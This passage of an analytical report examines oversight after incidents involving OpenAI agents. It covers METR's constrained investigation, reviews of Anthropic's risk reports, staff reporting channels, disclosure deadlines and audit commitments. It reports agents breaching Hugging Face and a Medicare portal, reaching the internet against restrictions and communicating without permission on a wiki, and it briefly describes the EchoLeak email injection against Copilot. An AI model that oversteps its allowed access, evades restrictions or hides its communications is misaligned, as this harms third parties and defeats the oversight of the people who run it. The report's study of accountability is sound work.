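After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let outside researchers study what its agents had done. Wijk and colleagues were due to spend two days at its offices in late July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the number of transcripts rose to about 1,300.

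METR, where two of the three researchers work, had called for much wider access in such cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares METR's request with what the researchers received.

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
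| Complete transcripts | Just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the role of training was out of scope |

This work can reasonably be called independent, because the researchers took no payment, reached their own conclusions and published unflattering details about OpenAI. To test whether the company had given them enough data, they also chose 100 messages at random and traced each to the agent that wrote it.

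But OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed scope left out the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. The researchers also used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mainly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. That model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

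METR also faced a subtler pressure because it needs companies to keep inviting it in. Its researchers were unusually frank in writing that this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A financial auditor has a similar reason to keep a client happy, but the law requires many listed companies to hire an auditor, while OpenAI could have declined to invite METR.

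Their formal scope began on 26 June and so included the alert of 27 June, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. The difference mattered little in practice, because nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

It is therefore reasonable to call the work an independent study of the agents' behaviour, but it was not an independent review of OpenAI's controls. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers validated the report's key findings. OpenAI hired those advisers, and Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

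### METR's reviews of Anthropic

How much an outside reviewer can tell the public depends heavily on the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that Anthropic had written about its own risks. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither.

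In October 2026 Anthropic offered better terms for future work, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), reports that six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can redact only narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

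Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but METR is there by invitation and lacks a bank regulator's legal powers. Overseers with access may also still not act. JPMorgan's supervisor received reports of breached limits and did not follow them up.

In August, METR had already begun a larger study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, although it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times.

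*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The comparison concerns the pace of research rather than a broken monitor, but it still tests whether a company's public safety report matches what the company knows. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

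The public wording was defensible as a description of the central estimate, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it left out how uncertain the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had worked on the OpenAI investigation, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

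On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may or may not have influenced the decision.

METR found the discrepancy because it could read both versions of the report. The public learned of it about three months after the August report, and still cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR was able to list important evidence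 it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

A review can also lead a company to correct its report. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR also published a list of the differences between the versions so that readers could see how its opinion had changed.

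### What staff can report

Employees may notice a failing control long before an auditor does. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, allows its employees to report concerns anonymously and bans retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. They can also go to an outside authority, such as California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first.

OpenAI's policy treats reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to reply within two working days, assigns the report to a team that can investigate it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone escalates a safety concern, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people have made the decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal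 investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

As a result, an employee who bypasses access controls may face an investigation, while a report that an AI agent did the same may lead only to a review. OpenAI has a reason to treat the two differently, since people can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough. But some safety concerns are factual. For example, an investigator could have established in late May whether agents had reached the internet from places where OpenAI had forbidden it.

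Such a review might also have approved the decision of 27 June, if the on-call staff had the authority to let the test continue. A reviewer would have had to notice that those staff lacked important information, such as what other teams had seen in May. The breach began 14 days after the alert, so even the 30-day target for misconduct reports would have been too slow.

The policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so the employees who told Fortune about the German wiki took a risk, whether or not their account was accurate. EU law may protect people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action.

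Some employees make their criticism public by resigning. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's former job makes his criticism worth taking seriously, but outsiders cannot easily test a general statement about culture. The criticism also came almost three months after the Hugging Face breach. A dated report about a particular control would have been a more useful warning, even if only the board had seen it.

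Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the policy how well the channel works. The company could publish how many safety concerns staff raised each year, how long the reviews took and how often they changed a decision. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since staff may have few concerns or little trust in the process.

### Disclosure rules and the German wiki

After the wiki episode became public in September 2026, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing misalignment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Many of the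 cases were therefore months old when the public learned of them.

Publishing them was still an improvement on treating such events mainly as research findings. But when a company writes and applies its own disclosure rules, outsiders can't see which cases it left out. An auditor could check for omissions by randomly sampling internal incident records and counting how many met the rules but were never made public.

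The EU code that OpenAI signed already gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. On 20 July, OpenAI identified a link between its agents and the Hugging Face attack, so a five-day limit would have run out on 25 July.

The Next Web points out that the wiki fits these categories poorly. Agents did not break into the site, and there was no obvious serious harm to anyone. Yet the posts were evidence that agents were communicating without permission and that OpenAI's restrictions had failed. In the oil industry's four-tier scheme, they might have counted as a challenge to the safety systems, which is one of the lower tiers that companies mostly do not disclose. A rule based on harm will miss many events that could serve as warnings.

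The deadlines also run only from the moment the company becomes aware of an incident. If a team sees a problem and tells nobody, the company may argue that the team's knowledge does not count and the deadline has not begun to run. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities rather than to the public, and the victim may not receive one. Even a prompt report to the AI Office about the Medicare breach might not have reached the Australian agency that ran the portal.

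Stricter rules would not remove the temptation to stay silent, because some American studies of financial controls suggest that disclosure can lead to lawsuits and to managers losing their jobs. Companies might resist less if they had to report a shorter list of facts within days rather than give a full explanation. METR acknowledges that a thorough investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

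### What an incident report needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify what investigators need to know to explain why an agent caused harm. They look for causes in how developers built the agent, in its task and tools, and in the errors it made. Because some of the evidence is private or commercially sensitive, they separate what a company should put in a report from what it should keep for investigators.

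| Evidence | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning, with times |
| The AI system | Exact version and links to public documents | Training details and a log of changes |
| Tools | What each tool does and which version the agent used | What the agent did with it, and any errors |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for this with EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers use a malicious email to extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Public notices described what could happen, but the right remedy depends on whether the assistant failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or recognised them and obeyed anyway. Outsiders could not tell which without the logs and the assistant's reasoning.

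The logs are useful only if the company still has them. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened by searching old records. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it for risky uses. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default for ordinary inputs and outputs as an example. If OpenAI had deleted the agent's records after 30 days, it might never have found the breach.

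Their framework focuses on the agent, so a report could satisfy it and still leave out what staff did. It could explain how agents reached Hugging Face without mentioning that staff had let a related test continue two weeks earlier. To learn how a control failed, investigators also need to know when someone first saw a warning, whom they told, who decided to continue and what that person knew. A company can usually record these facts within a day, while people still remember them.

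### What companies must do by law and what they have promised

The most immediate changes come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

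Neither deadline had arrived by 5 December. The companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may have to agree with each company on what to check. The original pledge is also ambiguous because, according to Anthropic, companies promised to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An evaluator might test only what a model can do, while an auditor could examine whether alerts reach someone who can stop the model.

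| Check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal audit | Voluntary. Signatories to the EU code must arrange some form of assurance for the board |
| METR's reviews | Voluntary, on terms agreed with each company |
| OpenAI's publication of misalignment cases | Voluntary |
| Reports of serious incidents to EU authorities | Required by the AI Act for the most capable models |
| Reports of critical safety incidents in California | Required by state law |
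| Safety teams and outside auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary, due by 31 December |

A voluntary arrangement can still be useful, as METR's access to Anthropic's private risk report shows. But a company can narrow its scope or end it when the findings become uncomfortable, which is when outsiders most need them. The January standards could reduce this problem if they required auditors to report directly to the board, choose their own samples and publish any limits the company placed on their work.
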